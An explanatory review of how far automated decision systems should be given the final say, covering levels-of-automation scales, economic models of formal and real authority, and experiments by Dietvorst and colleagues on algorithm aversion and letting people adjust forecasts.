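# Full delegation or a human in the loop: effects on use, confidence and accuracy

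## Who has the last word, and what the choice affects

An automated decision system turns information about a case into an output, such as a score, a forecast or a recommended action. Companies and public bodies already use such systems to assess job applicants, set bonuses and inform bail and parole decisions (Sele and Chugunova, 2024, *Putting a human in the loop*). Whoever builds one must decide whether the output takes effect as it stands, whether a person can change it first, or whether the system decides some cases and leaves the rest to a person. For some decisions, the law limits this choice by requiring human review.

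Who has the last word can affect whether people use the system, how confident they are in the result, and how accurate it is. Improving one of these may worsen another. For instance, letting reluctant staff correct the system might persuade them to use it, but their corrections might make the results less accurate.

### One forecast under six arrangements

Suppose that a school district wants to forecast each student's performance on a national mathematics test to plan its courses. Analysts have built a statistical model from the records of earlier students. It predicts a student's percentile from nine facts, including the family's socio-economic status, the student's favourite subject and the highest degree the student expects to earn. Researchers have used this same task in experiments on people's willingness to rely on algorithms, but the district and the figures below are invented. For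 one student the model forecasts 70, meaning that the student should do better than about 70% of test-takers. A school counsellor who reads the same nine facts would have guessed 55.

Under full delegation, 70 becomes the district's forecast. The counsellor may or may not see it, but she cannot change it.

Under free adjustment, she sees the 70 before it takes effect and can replace it with any number. Suppose she overrides it with 58, which is most of the way back to her own guess. This cuts the error from 18 points to 6 if the student ends up at the 52nd percentile, but raises it from 6 points to 18 if the student ends up at the 76th. Free adjustment allows overrides but doesn't determine whether they help or harm accuracy.

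Limited adjustment restricts how much the counsellor can improve or worsen the forecasts. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) let some participants move every forecast by up to 10 percentiles, and let others change 10 out of 20 forecasts by any amount. Under the 10-percentile limit, the counsellor can go no lower than 60, and she can't add or remove more than 10 points of error for any one student. The other limit lets her make very large changes, but only to 10 forecasts, so she has to choose the students for whom she thinks a change matters.

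Under an approve-or-veto rule, she can accept the forecast of 70 or block it, but she cannot change it to 65. The designer also needs a rule for what happens after a veto, because the district might use her own forecast of 55, ask a colleague, or go without a forecast for that student.

All of these arrangements except full delegation have a human in the loop, meaning that a person sees each output and can act on it before it takes effect. With a human on the loop, the model's forecasts enter the record automatically while the counsellor monitors them, and she can step in to stop one. If she is busy or away, the forecast of 70 stands, whereas with a human in the loop it would wait for her.

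Selective automation divides the students between the model and the counsellor. The model might decide alone wherever its past errors on similar students were small, and leave the rest to the counsellor. She has the last word on her share and no say over the other students, so the rule that sorts them, and who wrote it, matter a good deal.

Writers use these terms differently. Lubars and Tan (2019), in *Ask not what AI can do, but what AI should do*, use a simpler four-step scale, from no AI assistance to full automation. They reserve "human in the loop" for designs in which the AI leads and asks a person for suggestions or confirmation, and use "machine in the loop" for those in which the person leads and the AI helps. Sele and Chugunova apply "human in the loop" to free adjustment, which Lubars and Tan might well call "machine in the loop". Comparing studies by label alone will therefore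 sometimes mean comparing different designs.

### The levels-of-automation scale

Engineers have long ranked such arrangements on a ten-step scale that originated in Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank's work on the remote control of machines. The table follows the wording in *Automation* (2003), a chapter of the US Federal Aviation Administration's human factors design standard, and adds what each level would mean for the counsellor.

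| Level | What the system does | What it means for the counsellor |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Acts with no human intervention | She never hears of the 70 |
| 9 | Acts, and reports only if the system finds it necessary | She hears of a few forecasts |
| 8 | Acts, and reports only on request | She can look the 70 up |
| 7 | Acts, then reports | A notice of the 70 reaches her afterwards |
| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | The 70 stands unless she blocks it in time |
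| 5 | Acts once the user approves | The 70 stands only if she approves it |
| 4 | Suggests one option | She sees the 70 and enters a number herself |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | She sees a short list, say 60, 65 and 70 |
| 2 | Sets out all the options | She sees every possible band of scores |
| 1 | Gives no assistance | She has only the student's profile |

Full delegation covers levels 7 to 10, which differ only in what the counsellor is told. Level 6 is one form of human on the loop. Approval is level 5 and free adjustment is level 4, although the screen design can make them hard to tell apart. For example, Sele and Chugunova filled in the recommendation beforehand, so participants could submit it unchanged or type over it.

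Two of the arrangements don't fit the scale well. Limited adjustment matches no single level, because the counsellor has full authority within a band of 10 percentiles and none outside it. Selective automation spans two levels, perhaps level 10 for the students the model handles and level 1 or 4 for those the counsellor handles. It divides the work by case, regardless of workload, whereas what the FAA calls adaptive automation moves tasks between user and system in real time as circumstances change, for example when the user has too much to do.

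In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) added a second dimension, the kind of function being automated. They wanted a basis for deciding which functions to automate and how far, and they distinguished four kinds: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Each can be automated to a different level. The district's software might collect the nine facts and compute the 70 by itself, but only suggest a course for the student and leave the enrolment to the counsellor. Calling the whole system "automated" or "manual" would hide which functions she has a say in.

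The scale has been used to guide design. For tasks with greater uncertainty and risk, the FAA advises designers to go no higher than level 4, where the system suggests a preferred option. That advice assumes that the person making the final decision will contribute something useful. Jamieson and Skraaning, two human factors researchers, give a reason to be cautious about this assumption. They agree with their colleague Kaber that existing models of levels of automation may not describe how operators behave in complex systems, and that the models' predictions can fail to match what happens in real ones. A level is defined by who may decide, so a counsellor who approves every forecast without reading it is still at level 5.

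For the same reason, it helps to distinguish advice from a transfer of authority. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) separates consultation, in which a person seeks suggestions from an AI system but keeps full control of the final decision, from delegation, in which the person hands over decision authority. The paper then counts accepting an AI's answer as delegation. On a stricter view, a person who accepts an answer she has seen and could have rejected has taken advice, because she had the last word until she accepted it. She transfers authority when she commits herself to outputs that she has not seen and will not be able to change. Researchers use "delegation" for both behaviours, which require different amounts of trust.

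### How researchers measure uptake, confidence and accuracy

Uptake is how often people choose to use the system when they are free not to. The simplest measure is a share, so if 60 out of 100 counsellors pick the model, uptake is 60%. Studies calculate this share differently. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, asked each participant to choose once whether to rely only on the model or only on the human forecaster for all 10 forecasts that counted towards a bonus. Sele and Chugunova asked four times, once before each block of five students, so their share is a share of choices, and the same person can choose the model for one block and not for another.

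A share does not record how far people follow a system once they have it. For that, researchers compute the weight a person gives to the advice:

weight = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

The counsellor first estimated 55, saw the model's forecast of 70 and entered 58. She moved 3 of the 15 points towards the model's forecast, which gives a weight of 0.2. A weight of 0 means that she ignored the model and a weight of 1 that she adopted its forecast. The formula needs an estimate made before she saw the advice. If a study shows the advice at once, the researchers can only record how far her final forecast is from it, here 12 points.

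In their 2016 paper, Dietvorst and colleagues define "using an algorithm" as giving positive weight to its forecast, so use is a matter of degree. One of their groups received the model's forecasts without first choosing whether to have them, so the results can show how closely that group followed the model but not what share of it would have chosen the model. Uptake can also be high when the weight is low. If every counsellor chooses the adjustable model and then replaces nearly all of its forecasts, uptake is 100% and the weight is close to zero.

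Confidence is how sure a person says she is that a decision is right, whether or not it is. Researchers measure it by asking, and the answer depends on the question. Dietvorst and his co-authors used a five-point scale from "none" to "a lot", and asked separately about the model's estimates and the participant's own. Sele and Chugunova used a scale from 0 to 100, and asked about the submitted predictions as well as the two sources of recommendations. A counsellor could have little confidence in the model, more in herself, and most in the number she produced with the model's help. Answers given after the forecasting may also reflect how the work felt, as well as what the person expected beforehand.

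Researchers can check a confidence judgment against what happened if it is stated as a frequency or probability, but not if it is a rating such as "4 out of 5". In some of their 2015 studies, Dietvorst and colleagues also asked participants what percentage of the time the model's estimates and their own would fall within 5 percentiles of the truth. Calibration is the match between stated probability and actual frequency. If the counsellor says she is 80% sure that each of 50 forecasts will land within 10 percentiles of the truth, and 40 do, she is well calibrated. If only 25 do, she is overconfident. An arrangement that raises confidence improves calibration only if people were underconfident before or their accuracy rises to match.

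Accuracy is how close the final decision comes to the truth. For numerical forecasts, the usual measure is the average absolute error, which is the distance between forecast and outcome, regardless of direction, averaged over all students. For yes-or-no decisions, such as whether a student will pass, it is the share of correct classifications. Numerical forecasts can also be classed as right or wrong by setting a tolerance, but this can rank forecasters differently than average error does. Suppose one forecaster makes errors of 4, 4, 4 and 28 percentiles, and another makes four errors of 8 percentiles. The first has the larger average error, 10 against 8, but three of the first forecaster's forecasts fall within a tolerance of 5 percentiles and none of the second's do. A designer who worries about rare large mistakes will prefer the second forecaster.

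### What people would do without the system

The share of people who choose a model means little unless we know what the alternative was. In most of the 2015 studies by Dietvorst and his co-authors, the alternative was the participant's own forecasts, and in one it was another participant's. Sele and Chugunova offered a choice between the model and another person because people generally discount advice relative to their own judgment, whoever gives it. A counsellor who rejects the model in favour of her own forecast may distrust the model, overrate her own judgment, or dislike taking advice. If she rejects it in favour of a stranger's forecast of known and equal quality, the last two explanations largely no longer apply. Uptake figures from the two designs are therefore not directly comparable.

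The alternative also determines what uptake is worth. If the people who decline the system would have had much the same errors as those who accept it, then

overall error = uptake × error with the system + (1 − uptake) × error of the alternative

Suppose that half the counsellors use the model under full delegation, with an average error of 17 points, and 80% use it under free adjustment, with an average error of 19 points because some overrides do harm. If counsellors working alone are off by 25 points, the overall error is 21 points under full delegation and 20.2 under free adjustment, so the district does better to allow overrides. If only the counsellors' own error changes, to 18 points, the overall errors become 17.5 and 18.8, and full delegation does better.

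Sometimes a counsellor who rejects the model has no time to make her own forecast, so the student gets no forecast and no plan. The average error then excludes that student, and measured accuracy may even improve if the hard cases are the ones that drop out. A study of forecast errors will not measure the harm to students left without a plan.

### Names for using a system too little or too much

Algorithm aversion is the avoidance of an algorithm that is at least as accurate as the alternative, typically after seeing it err. A counsellor who avoids a model that is less accurate than she is makes a sensible choice and does not show algorithm aversion. Algorithm appreciation is the tendency to give advice more weight because it comes from an algorithm rather than a person. To detect it, a researcher has to hold the quality of the advice constant and vary only where people believe it came from.

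Automation bias is following an automated recommendation when other available information shows that it is wrong. The FAA describes it as using automation as a rule of thumb instead of actively seeking and processing information, and distinguishes two kinds of resulting error. The counsellor commits an error of omission if the software stops updating its records and she fails to notice. She commits an error of commission if she accepts the forecast of 70 while a run of failed mathematics papers is on her desk. If she had only the information the model had, accepting the forecast might have been an honest mistake, so a reviewer's acceptance of a wrong forecast is not by itself proof of automation bias.

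## Economic theory of who should decide

The district's choice between full delegation and free adjustment depended on five invented numbers. Replacing them with variables gives a general condition for when letting people change the output lowers the average error. Economists have also asked what determines these numbers, because how hard a person works on a case may depend on who makes the final decision.

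### The basic accounting

Let a be the system's average error when nobody changes its output, and h the average error of whatever people do when they decline to use it. Let d be the error that human changes add, averaged over all cases in which someone uses the system, including those the person leaves alone. Uptake is uD under full delegation and uH under human control, which here means any arrangement that lets a person change the output. The earlier formula for overall error then gives uD × a + (1 − uD) × h under full delegation and uH × (a + d) + (1 − uH) × h under human control. Subtracting the second expression from the first shows that human control gives the lower average error when

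(uH − uD) × (h − a) > uH × d

The left side is the gain from additional users, calculated as their share multiplied by the error each avoids. The right side is the loss from overrides. This loss can affect everyone who uses the system, including people who would have used it without any control, so a modest d can cancel the gain from a large increase in uptake. In the district's first case, the gain was 0.3 × 8 = 2.4 points and the loss was 0.8 × 2 = 1.6. When the counsellors' own error fell to 18, the gain fell to 0.3 and the loss stayed at 1.6.

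Dividing both sides by uH shows that control is worthwhile only if d, the harm done by overrides, is less than (1 − uD/uH) × (h − a). For the district, this limit is 3 points. It would have been 1 point if 70% of counsellors had accepted full delegation.

If h = a, people who decline the system forecast just as well without it. Greater uptake then does not improve accuracy, and human control is better only if overrides reduce error. If h is below a, persuading people to use the system makes the forecasts worse.

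A negative d means that overrides help on average. If the counsellors' changes cut the error by 2 points, free adjustment would beat full delegation even if it lowered uptake from 50% to 41%. The sign of d has to be measured, and it can vary within one firm. *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice* (Grand-Clément and Pauphilet, 2022) describes a field experiment at a car-parts retailer in which merchants' overrides raised profitability for products in their growth stage but lowered it for products in decline and overall.

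This comparison assumes that people who decline the system resemble those who use it. The assumption matters most for people who would refuse full delegation but accept a system they can adjust. Suppose these counsellors refuse because they are good forecasters, with an average error of 19 points, lower than their colleagues'. Persuading them to use the system then reduces their error by 2 points each instead of 8, the overall gain drops to 0.6 points, and full delegation does better. People who refuse under both arrangements don't affect the comparison, since their error is the same either way. People may also decline case by case, for students on whom the system does badly, and those who accept only an adjustable system may override it more than other users do.

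### Formal and real authority

The accounting treats a, h and d as fixed, but Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, give a reason they might not be. They distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision, and show how each affects the effort people put into gathering information.

In their model, a superior and a subordinate choose among several projects that look alike at first. The superior's favourite is worth B to her, and the subordinate's favourite is worth b to him. She gets αB if his favourite goes ahead, and he gets βb if hers does, where α and β lie between 0 and 1 and measure how far their interests agree. Some projects are so bad that neither would pick one without knowing the payoffs. Each can put effort into investigating, and she then learns all the payoffs with probability E, while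 he learns them with probability e.

If the superior keeps the right to decide, she picks her favourite whenever she is informed. When she isn't, she accepts the subordinate's proposal, because αB is better than nothing. His effort therefore makes a difference only when she has learned nothing, and he works until the marginal cost of effort equals (1 − E)b. If she gives him the right to decide, she can no longer overrule him, and the marginal benefit of his effort rises to (1 − βE)b. With b = 1, β = 0.5, E = 0.6 and an effort cost of e²/2, he learns the payoffs 40% of the time when she keeps authority and 70% of the time when he has it.

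She loses control in exchange for this initiative. When both are informed, she now gets αB instead of B. She also investigates less, because her findings count only when he has none. The formal right to decide changes the outcome only when both parties know the payoffs, so it is worth little to someone who rarely learns them.

Aghion and Tirole add a second reason to delegate, which is that people are more willing to take part when they have a say. This reason is closer to the uptake term in the accounting. Ignoring effects on effort, they find that a superior should delegate decisions that matter a lot to the subordinate and little to the superior, and keep those where the subordinate trusts the superior or the superior cannot trust the subordinate. A district might likewise let counsellors adjust forecasts to secure their cooperation.

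The person with formal authority over a decision can lose real authority over it. A superior with too many subordinates has little time for each proposal, and approves many that she would have rejected had she looked into them. She also checks a project less carefully the sooner it will become obsolete, and if her interests are close enough to her subordinate's, she approves it without checking. A human reviewer with a long queue of automated recommendations is in a similar position. She has formal authority over every case, but the system has real authority over those she doesn't examine. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) offers some evidence of this, reporting that experienced software developers tend to assume an AI agent's code is correct if it passes its tests.

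In Aghion and Tirole's model, a superior may welcome being overloaded because her subordinates work harder when they know she will seldom overrule them. This part of the analogy doesn't apply to software, which doesn't work harder when it is overruled less, so overloading the person who reviews automated decisions reduces control without increasing initiative.

Their intermediate case, contingent delegation, resembles a human on the loop. The subordinate acts without prior approval, and the superior can stop him afterwards, though stopping him involves some loss. She does so only when letting him continue would cause a greater loss, so she overrules him in large disagreements but not small ones. His initiative and her loss of control both fall between their levels in the two pure arrangements.

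### Why a better AI can reduce human effort

*The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) adapts this model by replacing the superior's own investigation with an AI. The organisation gives either the AI or a human employee the right to decide, and the employee then chooses how hard to work. The party without that right reports its findings, and the other picks the project. The AI identifies the payoffs with a probability E that is known to everyone, and it then selects the project the organisation likes best. The employee identifies them with probability e and prefers the project she likes best.

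If the employee decides, the organisation gets αB when she is informed, and otherwise relies on the AI:

e × αB + (1 − e) × E × B

If the AI decides, the order is reversed:

E × B + (1 − E) × e × αB

Her marginal benefit from effort is (1 − βE)b when she decides and (1 − E)b when the AI does. She works harder when she decides, because she then always gets the project she wants if her effort makes her informed. Both benefits fall as E rises, because her own findings make a difference less often when the AI is better, so she makes less effort. Athey and colleagues call this falling "asleep at the wheel".

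The table gives a worked example with B = b = 1, α = 0.9, β = 0.5 and an effort cost of e²/2.

| AI's chance of identifying the payoffs (E) | Employee's effort if the AI decides | Organisation's payoff if the AI decides | Employee's effort if she decides | Organisation's payoff if she decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| 0.4 | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 0.7 | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.65 | 0.83 |
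| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.91 | 0.55 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.95 |

Giving the final say to an AI that succeeds 40% of the time cuts the organisation's payoff from 0.90 to 0.72, because the employee puts in less effort and the AI's contribution doesn't make up for it. The payoff doesn't return to 0.90 until the AI succeeds about 89% of the time. The payoff falls less if the employee keeps the final say, which is the better arrangement until the AI's success rate reaches 87.5%. Above that rate, the AI should decide.

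These figures favour the argument. Without an AI, the employee always learns the payoffs, so a weak AI can add almost nothing and may do considerable harm. Athey and colleagues' general result is more limited. The organisation always prefers a more reliable AI if the employee's interests are far enough from its own, or if her effort responds little to the AI's quality. If neither condition holds, it may prefer a less reliable one.

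They sort the possibilities into four types. "Replacement AI" is very reliable, makes the decision, and is worth improving further. "Augmentation AI" is weaker and supports a well-aligned employee, who makes the final decision and whose effort hardly drops as the AI improves. "Unreliable AI" makes the decision, but the organisation deliberately keeps it less reliable than it could be so that the employee keeps working on the cases it misses. With "antagonistic AI", the employee decides, but the AI favours options she dislikes, which gives her a reason to investigate and avoid them.

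The last two types are hard to recommend on this model alone. It holds the employee's participation fixed, so employees cannot refuse to work with an antagonistic system. In the accounting, deliberately making a system worse raises *a* and may well lower uptake too. An organisation can also sustain effort without damaging the system, by checking the employee's work or paying for results. These objections don't undermine the model's warning that a system may improve when tested alone while the decisions people make with it get worse.

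### Counting the same evidence twice

Even a diligent reviewer can make a mistake when combining the system's output with what she already knows. In *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) study one such mistake, correlation neglect, in which a person treats two sources as independent although they share evidence. Suppose the counsellor expects a low score because the student doesn't plan to go to university, and the system's forecast is low partly for the same reason. If she takes the agreement as confirmation and lowers her estimate further, she counts the same fact twice.

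Amin and colleagues show that, for squared error and similar measures, the benefit of giving a person the AI's output equals the value of the new information in it minus the loss from using the output imperfectly. Assistance does harm when the loss exceeds that value. A perfect reasoner would never do worse by seeing the output, since she could always ignore it.

To find out when the loss dominates, they assume that the person and the AI each average a number of clues drawn from a common pool. The overlap, λ, is the share of the AI's clues that the person already has. Precision is one divided by the variance, so a more precise source has smaller errors. Let τ0 be the precision of what everyone knows beforehand, τH that of the person's evidence and τA that of the AI's, and let T be their sum. The expected squared errors are

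person alone: 1 / (τ0 + τH)

AI alone: 1 / (τ0 + τA)

person with AI, neglecting correlation: 1/T + 2λτA/T²

If all three precisions equal 1, the person and the AI each have an error of 0.50 when working alone. The table compares how well a perfect reasoner and a person who neglects correlation would do with both sources.

| Overlap | Perfect reasoner with AI | Person who neglects correlation |
|---|---|---|
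| 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 0.45 | 0.42 | 0.43 |
| 0.75 | 0.47 | 0.50 |
| 0.85 | 0.48 | 0.52 |

In the accounting, d is −0.17 with no overlap, zero at an overlap of 0.75 and slightly positive above that. The same reviewer, with the same habits and an equally good system, can therefore help or harm depending on how much overlap there is in the domain.

The human decision-maker believes the sources are independent, so she expects a squared error of 1/T, or 0.33, however much the AI's information overlaps with hers. She is right when all of the AI's information is new to her, but at an overlap of 0.85 her actual error is more than 50% larger than she expects. The theory therefore shows how advice can raise confidence and lower accuracy at the same time.

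Who should decide as the AI improves depends on the overlap. When the overlap is below one half, the assisted person does better than both the AI and the unassisted person until the AI becomes good enough to do better alone. With τ0 and τH still at 1 and an overlap of 0.45, that happens when the AI's precision is about 1.5 times the person's. When the overlap is between one half and 0.75, a weak AI makes the person's decisions worse, a better one improves them, and an even better one should decide alone. The range in which the AI helps can be narrow, such as 0.68 to 1.10 times the person's precision at an overlap of 0.67. Above 0.75, assistance is never the best option, so the person should decide alone until the AI is more precise than she is, and then the AI should decide alone.

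Amin and colleagues conclude that full automation eventually becomes the better choice if AI improves and people's use of it doesn't. This result depends entirely on the mistake people make in using AI, because a perfect reasoner would always have something to add. They therefore suggest training systems to predict what people miss and designing displays that separate new information from what the user already has. They also argue that the overlap between the AI's information and the user's stays roughly constant as AI improves, provided the AI keeps drawing on the same kinds of sources. New sensors or a change in what people attend to would alter that overlap.

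How much this applies to the district is uncertain. The counsellor and the system read the same nine facts, so their information overlaps completely, and in this model a system with no clues of its own can't be more precise than she is. But a statistical system may still outperform her by weighing those facts better. Amin and colleagues' framework represents differences in what each side knows, but not in how well each side weighs it.

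### Advice for people who follow it only sometimes

Designers usually compute a recommendation as if people will always follow it. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet ask what to recommend when people follow advice only some of the time. In their model, a person follows the recommendation with probability θ at each step and otherwise keeps to her usual practice. They leave out her reasons for following or ignoring it, as the accounting does when it assumes that decliners resemble users.

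Following good advice part of the time can be worse than ignoring it. In Grand-Clément and Pauphilet's example, a doctor's usual treatment yields a total benefit of 0.50. An algorithm recommends a new treatment and a particular way of managing it, which together yield 0.55. If the doctor starts the new treatment but manages it by habit, the patient does badly. Following half of the recommendations yields only 0.275, and the advice is worth giving only if she follows more than 95% of it. If her habits instead suit the new treatment better than the algorithm's plan does, following half of the advice yields 0.775, more than following all or none of it.

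Grand-Clément and Pauphilet's remedy is to include θ and the person's habits in the calculation. The system then avoids recommending a first step that would lead to a situation the person tends to handle badly. If the designer knows both θ and the habits, advice chosen this way never does worse on average than current practice, since the system can always recommend current practice. In a simulated problem of when to repair a machine, ignoring partial adherence lost up to 13% of the achievable return when the operator's habit was never to repair, and up to 4% when the operator had better habits. Alibaba has tried a simpler version in its warehouses. It changed the recommended box sizes for orders where packers would probably overrule the recommendation, which reduced non-adherence by 19.3% and packing time by 4.5%, according to a study cited in Grand-Clément and Pauphilet's paper.

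Partial adherence changes the best recommendation only when one choice affects the next. If cases are independent, as the district's students are, the best recommendation is the same for every value of θ, and partial adherence changes only how much the recommendation helps.

People may also keep rejecting a good machine for reasons other than aversion. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet describe a model by de Véricourt and Gurkan in which a decision-maker sees the outcome only when she acts, for example by taking a biopsy. If she overrules the machine and does nothing, she never learns whether its recommendation was right. A rational person can therefore keep overruling an accurate machine indefinitely.

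### Predictions that data can test

The accounting inequality is true by arithmetic, but an experiment can refute the assumption that people who decline the system resemble those who use it. Researchers would need to randomly assign people to full delegation or human control, and collect everyone's own forecast before offering the system. They could then check whether people who use the system only when given control forecast better on their own than the rest. If they do, an average h taken from the whole group overstates the value of control.

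The theories of effort imply that people look up less information when the system decides, and even less as the system improves. Time spent on a case is weak evidence for this, because people may also work faster when they have good reason to trust the system. Their accuracy on cases where the system gives no answer would be stronger evidence. Athey and colleagues make the more surprising claim that combined performance can fall as a weak system improves. A steady rise in combined performance across several levels of system quality would be evidence against that claim.

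Aghion and Tirole suggest measuring real authority by counting how often superiors overrule subordinates, while correcting for proposals that subordinates withhold because they expect to be overruled. Software doesn't withhold recommendations for this reason, but a low override rate is still ambiguous because the reviewer may be checking the recommendations and agreeing with them, or not checking them at all. Planting known errors among the recommendations would distinguish the two cases.

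An experiment could test for correlation neglect by varying how much reviewers' information overlaps with the system's while keeping accuracy constant. One group of reviewers would receive facts that the system has already used, and another would receive equally informative facts that it lacks. If Amin and colleagues are right, the second group will make smaller errors with the system's help, but the two groups will report about the same confidence. The theory of partial adherence predicts that following half of a good system's advice should sometimes turn out worse than following none of it when early choices constrain later ones, but not when cases are independent.

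## Experiments on willingness to use an algorithm

In a 2015 paper, Dietvorst and colleagues suggested that people decline to use an algorithm more accurate than they are after seeing it make mistakes, because they lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a person who makes the same mistakes. Their later experiments tested whether giving these people a little control would make them more willing to use the algorithm.

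### Seeing the model err

In the first of the five 2015 studies, 361 people acted as university admissions officers. They used details such as test scores, interview ratings and work experience to predict how business students had ranked among their classmates. A statistical model also predicted the rankings from these details. One group first practised on 15 students and saw the true result each time, a second group watched the model do so, a third saw both sets of forecasts, and a fourth had no practice. Everyone then chose whether to be paid for their own forecasts or the model's on the next 10 students, earning $1 for each forecast within 5 percentiles of the truth.

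The model's forecasts were off by 22 percentiles on average and the participants' by 27. People who had watched the model were still much less likely to choose it than people who hadn't, while seeing their own larger errors did not significantly reduce people's preference for their own forecasts. The same thing happened when participants chose between the model and another person, and when they ranked US states by number of airline passengers, a task on which people's errors were nearly twice the model's. Across the five studies, 83% of those who saw both sets of forecasts saw the model do better, yet they were among the least likely to choose it. In the smaller of the two airline studies, the drop was not statistically significant among people who had seen the model do better, but it was clear in a repeat with 1,036 people.

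In the first study, most participants who saw both sets of forecasts bet on themselves, although they later rated the model as more accurate. They estimated that the model came within 5 percentiles 37% of the time and that they did so 32% of the time. The bonuses imply that the true figures were about 18% and 14%. Participants therefore overrated both forecasters but were nearly right about the gap between them, so misjudging the model does not fully explain their choice. Across the studies, most people who were equally confident in the model and the human forecaster also chose the human. Participants thought the model was more likely than a person to get a forecast exactly right, so they were not choosing the human in the hope of a perfect forecast.

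How easy the task seems also affects whether people use an algorithm. When Dietvorst and colleagues paid for forecasts within 20 percentiles of the truth instead of 5, fewer participants chose the model. Participants had about the same confidence in the model but more confidence in themselves.

Participants thought the model weighed information consistently, but that people were better at learning from mistakes and improving with practice. In seven preregistered studies, Reich, Kaju and Maglio (2022) found that consumers tend to avoid algorithmic advice because they assume, often wrongly, that algorithms can't learn from mistakes. Reich and colleagues propose telling people that the algorithm can learn. This is honest only if the system is updated on its errors.

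### Letting people change the forecasts

In the 2016 paper, Dietvorst and colleagues had people predict students' mathematics percentiles. In Study 1, 288 people learned that the model was off by 17.5 percentiles on average, and then made 20 forecasts for a bonus of up to $5. Only 32% of those who couldn't change the model's forecasts chose to use it, compared with 76% of those who could move each forecast by up to 10 percentiles and 73% of those who could overrule 10 of the 20. A fourth group could adjust the forecasts freely and wasn't given this choice.

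Study 2 tested how much control people need over an algorithm to be willing to use it, with 816 online participants. Among those who could not change the model's forecasts, 47% chose to use it, compared with 71%, 71% and 68% of those who could change its forecasts by up to 10, 5 and 2 percentiles, respectively. Reducing the limit from 10 percentiles to 2 made no detectable difference, but with about 200 people in each group, a true drop of up to 12 percentage points is still possible.

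People didn't use all the control they had. Those who chose the model in Study 2 moved its forecasts by an average of 5.0, 2.6 and 1.3 percentiles, about half of what the two wider limits allowed and two-thirds of what the narrowest allowed. In Study 1, those who could overrule 10 forecasts changed 8.5 on average, and only 39% changed all 10, as Dietvorst and colleagues report in an earlier draft.

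Permission to move a forecast by 2 percentiles had a surprisingly large effect, given that the model is typically off by 17.5. Dietvorst and colleagues conclude that people want some control over the result, but not necessarily more control. The wording of the choice may also have contributed. People without control chose between using "only" the model's estimates and using "only" their own, and had to type a sentence saying they couldn't change the model's estimates. The others could use the model's estimates and adjust them "if need be". In Knowledge at Wharton's interview *Wharton's Cade Massey and Joseph Simmons discuss how to overcome 'algorithm aversion'*, Simmons himself recommends avoiding all-or-nothing framing. The experiments can't separate how much people valued control from how much they disliked an offer that stressed its absence.

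People also want control over forecasts made by other people. In a supplementary study, letting participants adjust forecasts by up to 5 percentiles raised the share choosing the model from 46% to 69%, and the share choosing another person's forecasts from 21% to 41%. Part of what looks like algorithm aversion may therefore be a general reluctance to commit to someone else's judgment.

### Choosing again after a round of forecasts

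People in Studies 1 and 2 chose before they had used the model. In Study 3, Dietvorst and colleagues tested whether people would keep using it after seeing its errors. They assigned 818 people to one of three arrangements for 10 forecasts. Half had to use the model unchanged, a quarter could adjust it by up to 10 percentiles, and a quarter could adjust it freely. Participants then rated the process, learned how large their errors had been and chose an arrangement for 10 more forecasts. They could use the model unchanged, use only their own forecasts, or adjust the model, within a limit for some participants and freely for others.

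People who could adjust the model were more satisfied with the process than those who couldn't. They were also slightly more confident that it had worked well, but this difference was not statistically significant. People limited to adjustments of up to 10 percentiles were no less satisfied or confident than those who could adjust freely.

In every group, more than 80% chose to use the model in some form for the second round, even though they now knew how far off the first round had been. About half of those who had adjusted the model chose to do so again, with or without a limit. Another 30% chose to use it unchanged, compared with 12% of those who had been forced to use it unchanged in the first round. Those who had adjusted the model also rated it more highly relative to themselves.

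This last result suggests that control can make people more willing to give it up later. But the paper acknowledges another possible explanation. People who had to use the model unchanged made no forecasts of their own in the first round, so they got no feedback on their own accuracy. They may have chosen to rely on their own judgment because they had not yet seen its limits. Researchers could separate the two explanations by having people in every arrangement make practice forecasts and see the results.

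### Why accuracy rose

In Studies 1 and 2, people who could adjust the model within limits made smaller errors than people who could not change it. This was because far fewer of them declined the model, not because of the adjustments themselves. People who declined it used their own forecasts, which were worse, and were much more likely to make very large errors and earn no bonus.

In the second round of Study 3, the average error was 24.5 percentiles for people who used only their own forecasts and 18.2 for those who used the model unchanged. It was 17.9 for those who adjusted the model's forecasts within the limit, which is not significantly different from the unchanged model. For those who adjusted freely, it was 20.3. In the accounting, h is therefore 24.5, a is 18.2, and d, the harm from overrides, is close to zero with the limit and about 2 points without it.

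In Study 1, uptake was 32% without control and 76% with it, so control is worthwhile if overrides add less than 3.6 points of error. In Study 2, uptake was 47% and 71%, which lowers the limit to 2.1 points. Limited adjustment adds much less error than either limit. Free adjustment is only just under the second, even if it attracts as many people as limited adjustment does. These calculations are rough because people in the second round of Study 3 chose their own arrangement and may have differed in skill. The ranking is the same in a comparison that avoids this problem by counting everyone, whatever they chose. People offered limited adjustment made smaller errors on average than people offered free adjustment.

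When people have to use a model, letting them adjust it brings no gain in uptake to offset the harm to accuracy. In the first round of Study 3, when the researchers assigned people to an arrangement, those who had to use the model unchanged did significantly better than those who could adjust it freely, and about as well as those who could adjust it within a limit. An organisation that could compel its staff to use this model would therefore not improve accuracy by letting them override it. But Massey told Knowledge at Wharton that a graduate school that imposed a model on its admissions staff would face a "revolt". He and his colleagues have instead given schools a model as advice, and he says that staff there start out sceptical but come to follow it almost entirely. He was recalling his work with the schools and gave no figures, but his account is consistent with the choices people made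 in Study 3.

In Study 1, letting people adjust the model's forecasts freely still did better than offering an unchangeable model, which most people turned down. Those who adjusted freely were 8 percentiles from the model's forecasts on average, compared with 19 for people who forecast without seeing them. No one who adjusted freely had an average error above 28 percentiles. Seeing the model's forecast first seems to have kept their own forecasts close to it.

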